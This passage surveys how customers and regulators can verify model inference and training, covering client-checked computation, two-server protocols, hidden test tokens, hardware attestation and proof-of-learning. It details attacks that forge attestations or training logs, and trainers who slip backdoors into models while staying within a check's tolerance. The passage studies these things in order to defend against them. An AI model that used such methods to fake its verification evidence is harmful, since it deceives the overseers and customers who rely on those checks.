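To verify a full response, the client sends the prompt, and the server runs the whole model and streams the result of every matrix multiplication. The client calculates the remaining steps itself, which gives it the input to each multiplication, and then checks every multiplication. It also checks that each token has the highest score. Merbaum and colleagues say that the client could check random sampling with no extra overhead if both sides shared a seed.

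The client's calculations have to match the server's exactly, even if the client runs on a laptop and the server on a data-center GPU. Merbaum and colleagues therefore use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, which a common standard requires every chip to round identically, and always perform them in the same order. The multiplications use weights rounded to 8-bit whole numbers, so the customer gets a slightly altered model. In the three models tested, this changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by no more than 0.2 percent.

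For a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights, the client stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB. Including the checks, a laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 tokens a second with this model, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU generated 24 to 33. For Qwen3-32B, each check takes the laptop 8.5 milliseconds.

The server does no extra computation, but for Qwen3-32B it has to send about 13.8 MB per token, or 6.9 GB for a 500-token answer. The tests used a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At a tenth of that speed, each token would take more than a second. The laptop also has to receive the results for every token of the prompt, so even at the tested speed, a 1,000-token prompt would take almost two minutes to start producing an answer.

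A client that reuses its secret may want a new one, for example after it catches the server cheating. The usual method requires it to read all the weights again, which took more than 7 seconds for Qwen3-32B. Reading only a few rows of each matrix would be faster but would miss an error in any other row. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this with an error-correcting code, which spreads an error in one value over a large share of the encoded values. In one setup, that share is at least half, so 31 random picks all miss the error only about once in 2 billion times. Replacing the secret then takes about 1.5 seconds, but the client has to keep the encoded weights on disk, which takes 256 GB for Qwen3-32B.

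This check convinces only the client, because anyone who knows the secret could make up results that pass. It also requires open weights. However, the client doesn't need to trust whoever prepared the encoded weights, because the encoding contains no secret and anyone can recompute it.

Maverick can also hide the prompt by having the client add random numbers to every input before sending it. The client then has to exchange messages with the server for each multiplication, 257 times per token for Qwen3-32B. At 10 milliseconds per exchange, one token would take more than 2.5 seconds, so this mode suits machines in the same data center.

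### Two servers that must not collude

A client can hide a prompt by splitting the data between two servers. In the simplest version, the client splits (6, 8) into (1, 3) and (5, 5) and sends one to each server. The servers multiply these by the same matrix as before and get (7, 15) and (15, 35), which add up to the correct result, (22, 50). If the client chooses the split at random, neither server learns anything about the original numbers. This works for multiplication by public weights, but other steps of a model require more complicated protocols.

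Gupta and colleagues designed such a system for open models in August 2026. The client can detect cheating by either server, as long as the two don't cooperate, using information that the model's owner posts with the weights. To use Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB, and the servers do no work beyond running the model. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference that doesn't verify answers.

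Merbaum and colleagues point out that the protocol also assumes that whoever prepares the checking information does not collude with the server that does the computation. If that is right, the protocol is better suited to checking an independent host than a developer that hosts its own model. A customer also has little way to tell whether two companies are secretly cooperating, and if they were, they could read the prompt as well as defeat the check.

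Anchuri and colleagues also describe a two-server protocol, but it works like *Verde*, so it needs only one of the servers to be honest.

### Hidden test tokens in a private prompt

If a provider can't read the prompt, the user can hide test tokens in it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, from February 2026, proposes adding three tokens at random positions and instructing the model to process them separately from the real prompt. A trusted party has already run the claimed model on many such triples and published the resulting scores. The provider processes the whole encrypted prompt without knowing which tokens are tests, and the user compares the scores for the three tokens with the published ones.

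The scores can distinguish a model from close variants. In the tests, rounding differences between runs of the right model changed the scores by at most about 11 in total. An 8-bit copy changed them by at least 3,499, and a model given one extra training step changed them by at least 471.

The weakness is that a provider can skip some of the tokens and may still pass. If it processes a random half, all three tests fall in that half about one time in eight, as the sampling formula predicts. If it skips one token of a 128-token prompt, it passes about 98 percent of the time but saves almost no computation.

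To catch skipped tokens, the researchers also have the user add the same noise pattern, chosen from 100, to every real token. After the model runs, a small trained program guesses the pattern from the result for each token. If the provider skips a token, the guess there has at most a 1 percent chance of being right. But even when the provider is honest, each guess is right only about 99 percent of the time, and the user accepts the answer only if every guess is right. If the errors were independent, an honest run on a 128-token prompt would fail about 72 percent of the time. They may not be independent, because every token gets the same pattern. The user could tolerate a few wrong guesses, but then the provider could skip a few tokens.

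With SIGMA as the private system, generating one token of Llama-2-7B took 22.1 seconds, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. Private inference accounts for nearly all of that time, so the test tokens add little. Newer proof systems have removed most of this speed advantage. *Sable*, for example, proves a 4,096-token text from a model more than four times as large in 92.5 seconds. The method therefore makes sense mainly for users who would use private inference anyway. SIGMA splits the data between two servers, so the verification also fails if they collude.

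### What each method requires

| Method | Weights | Who must be honest | Who can check the answer | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path opening, Anchuri and colleagues | Open, because each check reveals some of them | Whoever published the commitment to the weights | A verifier who picks the path after the provider commits | 5.8 ms to commit and 3.4 MB per check for Llama-2-7B |
| FlashProve-Next, Song | Open or closed | Nobody, but bad work below the threshold always passes | Anyone, at any later time | 450 s of GPU time per proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights |
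| Maverick, Merbaum and colleagues | Open | Nobody but the client | Only the client, using its secret | No extra computation for the server; 13.8 MB per token for Qwen3-32B; 3.3 GB of client storage for Llama 4 |
| Two servers, Gupta and colleagues | Open | The servers must not collude, and the client relies on information from the model's owner | The client | No work for the servers beyond inference; 179 MB of client storage for Llama 2-70B |
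| Hidden test tokens, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* | Open | The party that computed the published scores; with SIGMA, the two servers must not collude | Only the user who placed the tokens | Three extra tokens, plus private inference at about 22 s per token for Llama-2-7B |

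## Signed statements from secure hardware

Some server chips can load software into a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software. This gives the user evidence about the machine that runs the model. The process takes almost no extra computation, and a well-configured model runs close to its normal speed. But the user has to trust the chip maker. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also showed that people who could open the server, or in some cases only control its software, could forge these statements.

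### From the chip to the user's program

The protected area, or trusted execution environment, is now usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the server's operator never has. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

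Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's H100 and H200 were the first GPUs with a confidential mode, and the newer B200 also has one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server that encrypts all data passing between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another. The user can check the whole arrangement before sending a prompt:

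1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The GPU signs a similar report about itself.
4. The user's program asks for both reports and sends a new random number, which the reply must include. This stops the provider from resending an old report.
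5. The program checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one published for the promised software.
6. If everything matches, the program opens an encrypted connection to the protected area and sends the prompt.

A measurement identifies the exact software but doesn't show what the software does. If a program forwarded half of all prompts to a cheaper model, the chip would sign its measurement like any other. The provider therefore has to publish the source code, and someone has to read it. The software must also be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and so the same measurement. Otherwise, users have to trust the provider's claim that the measurement belongs to that code.

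An attestation check that doesn't compare the machine's software with an approved list shows only that the chip is genuine. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent comparison of attested services, describes this problem at the company NEAR AI. Its gateway, the server that receives customers' requests, checked the machines behind it but had no list of approved software, so any up-to-date machine with Intel's protection passed. A client program called hermes-agent added the missing check on the user's side by keeping its own list.

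### Connecting the statement to the weights and the answer

The measurement covers what the machine loads at startup. The weights usually load from disk afterward, so a basic attestation would look the same whichever model the provider loaded.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models on secure hardware, has its attestation cover a hash of the weights and the code that checks the weights against it. Tinfoil starts from a particular release on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. It divides the weights into blocks and combines the blocks' hashes in a tree with a single root hash, which is included in the attested configuration. When the server loads the model, the operating system checks each block it reads against the tree, so a swapped or altered block fails the check.

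This also works for closed weights, because the user needs only the root hash. The insurer that wants to keep its model private could publish the root hash of the audited version and attest that its server loads those weights. An auditor with access to the model would still have to confirm that the hash belongs to it.

An attestation report doesn't show which machine wrote a later answer. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, proposes a signed receipt for each answer that covers the model's identity, the state of the machine, and hashes of the request and response. The company Phala uses a similar approach, described in its *Confidential AI API*. When the service starts, it generates a signing key inside the protected area, and the attestation includes the public half of the key. The service then signs every answer. As long as the secret half stays inside the protected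 area, a valid signature shows that the attested machine produced the answer.

The connection can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. The user's program can check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among those affected. According to Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, the server produces its attestation before the key that encrypts the conversation exists, so the attestation can't cover that key. The chips' own protection still works, but a user trying to verify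 which model answered may have checked a different machine from the one that received the prompt.

### Services that offer attestation

Several companies now sell attested inference:

| Service | What the user can check |
|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The hardware is genuine, the software matches open-source code in a public log, and the weights match a particular public release |
| Phala | A new attestation covers the gateway, the connection uses an attested key, and each response has a receipt |
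| NEAR AI | Intel, as a separate verifier, has checked the attestation, and the raw evidence is available to anyone who wants to repeat the check |

Users get these assurances only if their software checks the evidence. Phala warns that ordinary web clients do not verify its attestation, the connection key or the receipts. A customer who points an existing program at the service's address therefore gets unverified answers.

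Under NEAR AI's arrangement, which the company describes as separating the verifier from the operator, customers don't have to rely on NEAR AI's own checks. The arrangement adds less independence from the chip maker, since Intel also makes the processors.

Developers of closed models are interested in the technology too. Anthropic has published design principles for confidential inference, written with the security company Irregular. The principles are meant to protect users' data and the model's weights, and a system that follows them could also attest which weights it loaded.

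### How much confidential mode slows a model

A GPU in confidential mode calculates at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data and commands that move between chips. Researchers usually measure it as lost throughput, the drop in tokens or requests a server handles per second.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found small throughput losses that shrank as models grew. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a rented cloud server. They report 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of ordinary throughput, the baseline in the other studies, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

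| Study | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yin and colleagues, one H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | 6.9% |
| | | Largest practical batch | 3.2% |
| | Phi-3-14B | One request at a time | 4.6% |
| | | Largest practical batch | 2.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | Either | None measurable |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith, one H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
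| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 requests at once | 34.4% |
| | | 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 requests at once | 2.8% |
| | | 64 requests at once | 1.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 to 32 requests at once | 0.6% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1 to 8 requests at once | None measurable |
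| | | 64 or 128 requests at once | 5.4% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute much of this range to how the serving software uses the GPU. Each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the model wrote one token for each of eight customers per step. Each step used about 185 commands and took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. The delay stays about the same however many customers share a step, so it matters less in larger batches. Recording the whole step as a single command nearly removes the delay.

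The worst results, for Qwen3-8B, have another cause. The standard software normally copies out each new token while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the two steps don't overlap, so the GPU has to wait. A patch restores the overlap.

Wang and colleagues found a greater loss for the larger model, the reverse of the 2024 result, so model size alone is a poor guide to the loss. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it may do less calculation per token than Mistral-7B, which would make fixed delays more noticeable.

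When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt their messages to each other. For MiniMax-M2.7, the loss was about 14 percent with 256-token answers and about 1 percent with 2,048-token answers, because most of the communication that causes the loss happens while the model reads the prompt.

Loading a model takes much longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate from processor to GPU of 3.5 GB a second, against 51.6 GB normally. At those rates, loading the 140 GB of Llama 2-70B would take 40 seconds instead of about 3. This delay is rare for a provider that keeps one model in memory but frequent for one that switches between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that a server switching between models handled 45 to 70 percent more work without confidential mode.

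Two of these studies come from companies with an interest in low figures. Several members of the 2024 team worked for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai.

### Attacks on the server's memory

Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers encrypted 512 MB of memory. Encrypting a terabyte of server memory is harder, so chip makers gave up some of SGX's protections. On the newer server chips, the same value at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted data. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognize repeated values and, in some cases, work out a secret key. The chips also can't detect when the encrypted data they read is out of date.

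By the end of October 2025, researchers had published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap broke the attestation of Intel's SGX with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, and SC Media reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM used a $50 device that interferes with where the processor reads and writes. According to The Hacker News (2025), it could undermine attestation on both Intel and AMD systems and let a cloud provider add a hidden backdoor to a protected virtual machine.

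In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They say a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack also required control of the operating system. They took a key certified by Intel from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer.

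This also defeated the GPU's attestation. The researchers passed the check by presenting a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, while running the work without any protection. A provider with such a key could run any model on ordinary hardware and send customers valid signatures for the promised one.

In the attack on AMD's newest chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. A service that signs its answers keeps a similar key in the same kind of memory, so someone who extracted that key could sign answers from a different model.

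In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the missing check on whether data is current (*DDRop*, 2026). Their $159 device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. An attacker needs control of the host's software and one visit to the machine, and can install the device in minutes. On Intel TDX, the researchers replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's chip then signed the false measurement, so they didn't need to steal a key. The team is releasing the board designs and attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

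### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP require no physical access. They exploit the period when the server is setting up its protection and the host still controls parts of the system. *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) corrupted the table that records which virtual machine owns which part of memory, and forged attestation values. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) made AMD's security processor treat the protection as correctly set up when it was not. Tom's Hardware reports a 100 percent success rate for this attack. *Mior* (September 2026) achieved a similar result by a different method and could also produce valid attestation reports.

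A firmware update can fix a flaw in the setup, and a user's program can then reject reports from machines with older firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum version numbers that a report should show after the fix for Fabricked. AMD released the fix for its EPYC 9005 chips on November 26, 2025, and the researchers disclosed the attack in April 2026.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that checking the firmware version no longer helps on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

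An attack can also leak data without forging a report. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors through traces left in the chip's fast internal memory. This puts customers' prompts at risk, and possibly the keys that services use to sign answers.

The published work consists of researchers' demonstrations:

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Attestation affected |
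|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical | $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and Nvidia's GPU check |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Control of the host's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP |
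| BadFuse, from *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Software only | None | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | Intel TDX |

### What the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access, and that it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel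 and AMD secure enclaves*.

Intel recommended a stronger memory mode, available on its newer server processors, against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's false measurement worked in that mode too. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Intel also told customers to consider how well the operator physically protects its machines, and suggested that operators identify the chips they control. Some services have since begun checking that a chip is in a known, secure data center, or accepting only chips on an approved list. These measures make it harder for a stranger to join a network with a compromised machine kept at home, but they help less when the company under suspicion owns the data center.

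### Compared with cryptographic proofs

Attestation costs far less than a proof. The 4,096-token proof in *Sable* adds 6.4 cents to an answer that costs 0.13 cents. Confidential mode would add about 0.004 cents if it cut throughput by 3 percent, and about 0.08 cents if it cut it by 39 percent. The provider can also serve its usual floating-point model with random sampling, and the user doesn't have to wait minutes for a proof. But Cai and colleagues noted that users depend on providers to adopt the hardware.

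Attestation requires much more trust than a sound proof, which requires no trust in the provider's software or machines. An attestation is reliable only if the chip maker is honest, its firmware has no exploitable flaw and nobody with access to the server has tampered with it. The provider, whose honesty the user wants to check, often has that access.

How much these physical attacks matter depends on who runs the hardware. A small host that rents confidential servers from a large cloud company can't easily touch the memory modules without help from the cloud company's staff. In that case, attestation is good evidence that the host hasn't switched to a cheaper model to save money. But a developer that owns its data center has the physical access the attacks require. With a few hundred or a thousand dollars' worth of equipment, it could forge attestations for millions of answers, and customers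 couldn't tell them from genuine ones.

Some designs combine attestation with zero-knowledge proofs. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes one called OTR, which attests answers and also proves a random sample of them. A provider with a stolen attestation key would still fail when it had to prove an answer that the claimed model didn't write. As with any random audit that uses proofs, the provider would have to serve a version of the model whose answers it can prove.

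## Proof-of-learning and the attacks that spoofed it

A check on inference can show that certain weights produced an answer, but not how those weights were trained. A company that pays a cloud service to adapt a model may need to check that it got the training it ordered, a regulator may want to know which data a developer used, and a developer whose model has been stolen may need to show who trained it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the training.

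### What the trainer records

Training is a long series of small corrections. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 0.2 becomes 0.480.

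Jia and colleagues tested their scheme on two image-recognition models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. They trained these on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of 50,000 small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. Each model saw the whole set 200 times, and each pass, or epoch, took 390 steps, so a full run had 78,000 steps. The log of such a run contains:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every k steps
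- a list of the examples in each batch
- signatures of those examples, so that the trainer can't swap them later
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the model's design

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Any copy would have a later timestamp. These steps don't change the training.

### How the verifier checks the log

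1. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the distribution the trainer named. If the training started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log of its own.
2. For each epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
3. For each selected move, it loads the earlier checkpoint, confirms the signatures of the examples and repeats the k training steps.
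4. It measures the distance between its own result and the next checkpoint in the log. If the distance is larger than a tolerance δ, the log fails.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one.

The verifier checks the largest steps because honest training changes the weights a little at a time, while a false log is likely to contain a jump between unrelated models. If a log has one such jump and the verifier instead checks as many random steps as there are epochs, it has a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. In the researchers' tests, the jump was always much larger than any honest step, so checking the largest step in each epoch was enough to find it.

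The tolerance can't be zero because rounding differs between honest runs, and in training the differences accumulate over the steps. Jia and colleagues expressed these differences as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating a single step of ResNet-20's training gave an error of about 0.1 percent. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave 95.5 percent, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

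A software setting that removes some of the randomness reduced this to 56.9 percent, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with ResNet-50. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and choose a δ above the error of honest runs but far below the distance between unrelated models.

### What the log costs

A longer interval between checkpoints saves storage for the trainer but makes each check longer. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, the formulas in *Proof-of-Learning* give the following costs if the trainer stores the weights in 16 bits and the verifier checks one move per epoch:

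| Steps between checkpoints | Size of the saved weights | Share of the training that the verifier repeats | Share of the training examples that the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 4.2 GB | 2.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.4 GB | 26% | Practically all |
| 390 | 0.1 GB | 100% | All |

Jia and colleagues point out that many trainers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the last row requires no extra storage. But each epoch then has only one interval between checkpoints, so a verifier who checks one interval per epoch must repeat the entire training.

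Training a large language model would be much harder to log. One checkpoint of Llama 2-70B takes up 140 GB, so 200 of them would fill 28 TB. The verifier also sees much of the training data, which many developers keep secret.

### Why the scheme seemed secure

The scheme is useful only if faking a log takes at least as much work as honest training. Jia and colleagues assumed an adversary who has the finished weights, the settings and the training data, and can alter the data. The only thing the adversary doesn't know is the random choices made during the original training.

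They argued that such an adversary can't recreate the original log, because the number of paths that training could take grows exponentially with the number of steps. To make a different log by working backward from the finished weights, the adversary would need at least one gradient calculation per step, so this should take as much computation as training. They tried working backward on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and taking bigger steps to save time soon produced errors that a verifier would notice. In similar tests on the ResNet models, the starting weights they reconstructed didn't look random.

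They presented the general claim as a conjecture. They also warned that an adversary who knew the value of Q might get around the check on the largest moves, and suggested also checking some moves chosen at random.

### False logs at less than the cost of training

Later in 2021, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced logs that passed the check without doing the training. Their attack exploited the check's tolerance and assumed that the adversary could alter the training data. Their changes to the images were too small to see.

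The first of their three attacks failed. After about as much computing time as honest training, its error on CIFAR-10 was eight times that of an honest log. The other two worked on the same models and data that Jia and colleagues had used, and on ResNet-18 with 10 classes of ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The false logs had to reach a minimum length to pass, and above a certain length they took longer to make than the real training. The shortest log that passed divided by the longest that was still cheaper than training gives a rough estimate of the lowest cost:

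| Data | Second attack, share of honest training time | Third attack, share of honest training time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 38% |
| 10 classes of ImageNet | 17% | 3% |

Making a false log on the slowest of four GPUs took less time than honest training on the fastest, so an adversary didn't need better hardware to save time. The attacks also worked when the adversary and the real trainer had no CIFAR-10 images in common, so a verifier couldn't expose the false log by looking for altered copies of the real trainer's data.

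Zhang and colleagues note that a verifier who knows the dataset in advance can defeat the attacks by checking that nobody has changed it. A company that sends its own data to a cloud service for training knows the dataset. A court deciding who trained a stolen model may not know it, and a regulator examining a developer's private data does not.

### A dispute over the attacks

The seven researchers who proposed proof-of-learning all joined a 2022 reply, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues). They agreed that the scheme was insecure but disputed the evidence for this. They couldn't make the first attack work either, and argued that the second succeeded only because Zhang and colleagues had let the adversary choose the interval between checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, that interval was 100 steps, and the tolerance was 10 percent of the distance between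 unrelated models. The attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor of ten. They considered it easy to prevent because the verifier should set these values.

They then presented two attacks, which they tested on the original models and data. One exploits the single fixed tolerance used throughout training, and it worked even when the verifier checked every move. It needs at most one forward pass (one run of the model on a batch, without calculating gradients) per checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, honest training needs the equivalent of about 300 forward passes per checkpoint. Reducing the fixed tolerance enough to stop the attack could make honest logs fail verification.

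The other attack exploits the assumption that the largest moves represent the rest. An adversary who knows that the verifier checks five moves per epoch needs only those five to be genuine. In the tests, the verifier selected the five genuine moves every time. Jia and colleagues had warned of this weakness in 2021.

| Attack | Assumption exploited | Data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, second and third attacks | The adversary can alter its data before the verifier sees it, and the tolerance is loose | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, part of ImageNet | Less than honest training time, for logs within a certain range of lengths |
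| Fang and colleagues, fixed tolerance | One tolerance suits the whole training run | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | At most one forward pass per checkpoint |
| Fang and colleagues, largest moves | The largest moves represent the others | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | A few genuine moves per epoch and very little computation for the rest |

These logs contain steps that honest training would never produce, and they pass because the check is too lenient. Fang and colleagues also looked for a way to make a log whose every step was genuine with little computation. Their attempts failed, which fits the original conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The researchers traced the problem to open questions in learning theory, such as whether knowing a trained model's final weights makes it easier to find a valid path to them.

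Setting the tolerance raises a similar difficulty. Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a given share of honest runs. But finding it requires an exact description of the noise, which depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. They concluded that proving such a scheme secure was "not currently possible".

### Changing the check

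Fang and colleagues proposed accepting a logged move only if it differs from the verifier's own move by less than the length of the shorter one. If the verifier's move is almost zero, nearly any difference fails. The rule also rejects moves that point more than 60 degrees apart. It stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers couldn't rule out new ones.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (October 2024) that the weakness of retraining-based schemes "has not been fixed yet". They also broke a newer kind of scheme that looks for statistical signs of honest training instead of repeating the training.

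With Chang and colleagues' method, the trainer does not have to hand over its data. The verifier creates artificial examples that would move the weights along the logged path, trains new models on those examples and tests them on real data. If the log is false, the artificial examples should be poor and the new models inaccurate. The method resisted the attacks they simulated, including those that had broken earlier schemes. But the verifier picks as owner the claimant whose log leads to the most accurate models, so the method is better suited to settling a dispute between two companies than to helping a regulator check one developer's log.

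*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays an outside company to adapt an open model. The customer publishes the data and the exact recipe, and the company must commit to its checkpoints before anyone knows which stretches of training the verifiers will select. The verifiers repeat those stretches, as in the 2021 scheme, but compare gradients at the end of each stretch instead of weights, because a deviation can shrink when the gradient is converted into a change of weights. They also compare the whole range of differences, from smallest to largest, because an average could hide a large error in a few places.

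The limits on permitted differences come from honest runs on ten types of GPU. When Su and colleagues applied these limits to 3,000 further honest steps for each setup, at most 0.433 percent failed. The limits used in practice are three times as wide. The method caught every shortcut they tested, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or computing with fewer bits than promised.

A harder test involved a trainer who does most of the work honestly but slips in small changes to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. An ordinary benchmark barely registers this. In one experiment, the model gave all 10 planted answers, while its general accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent. The researchers compared their method with a version of the 2021 distance check that they built themselves. Against a trainer who knew the rule and stayed just within it, the distance check let through the following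 shares of the planted answers:

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

None passed the gradient check at any interval. These results come from the developers of the rival method, who also chose the tolerance for the distance check. But the pattern fits the earlier criticism that a wider interval needs a looser tolerance, which makes cheating easier.

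The gradient limits are still measured rather than proven, and they could be wrong for untested hardware or settings. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer's internal state, the running averages that some training methods use to calculate each weight update.

Other recent schemes change when checking happens or what the verifier holds. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks language models step by step during training to catch hidden backdoors early. The auditor sets the threshold by how much its own training runs differ from one another. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier holds the complete starting state, and a trainer's chance of cheating successfully depends on how much computation goes into the record. The scheme accounts for the possibility that the trainer and the program that builds the record work together.

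### Deposits and penalties

Repeating all the training would double the computation, so some schemes repeat a small part and punish any cheating they find. In *OVIG*, the company doing the training leaves a deposit, which it can lose if a randomly selected stretch of training fails the check. Five verifiers vote on each stretch. For a simulated run of a million steps with checkpoints every 2,000 steps, checking 5 percent of the stretches added 14.3 percent to the computation. Su and colleagues estimated that the verifiers' work would cost $6.20 and that a deposit of about $493 would be enough to deter cheating. The stored evidence took up 46 GB, compared with about 91 TB if the company saved every step. But the run trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights.

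That deposit is enough only if the company gains little from cheating. A run of this length has 500 stretches, and the verifiers check 25 of them, so they have a 5 percent chance of catching a company that cheats in only one. By the researchers' formula, if a hidden backdoor were worth $10,000 to the company, the deposit and the payment for the job would together have to exceed about $211,000.

The verifiers also need a reason to do the work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that when all trainers are honest, no payment scheme can motivate a verifier who cares only about money to check, because the verifier could report success without looking and earn the same. Rare cheating leads to a similar problem. If checking a stretch costs $1 and catching a cheat earns an extra $50, checking pays only when more than one log in 50 is false. Penalties that deter cheating therefore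 also weaken the incentive to check. *OVIG* avoids the problem by assuming that most of the verifiers are honest.

### Watermarks and seeds

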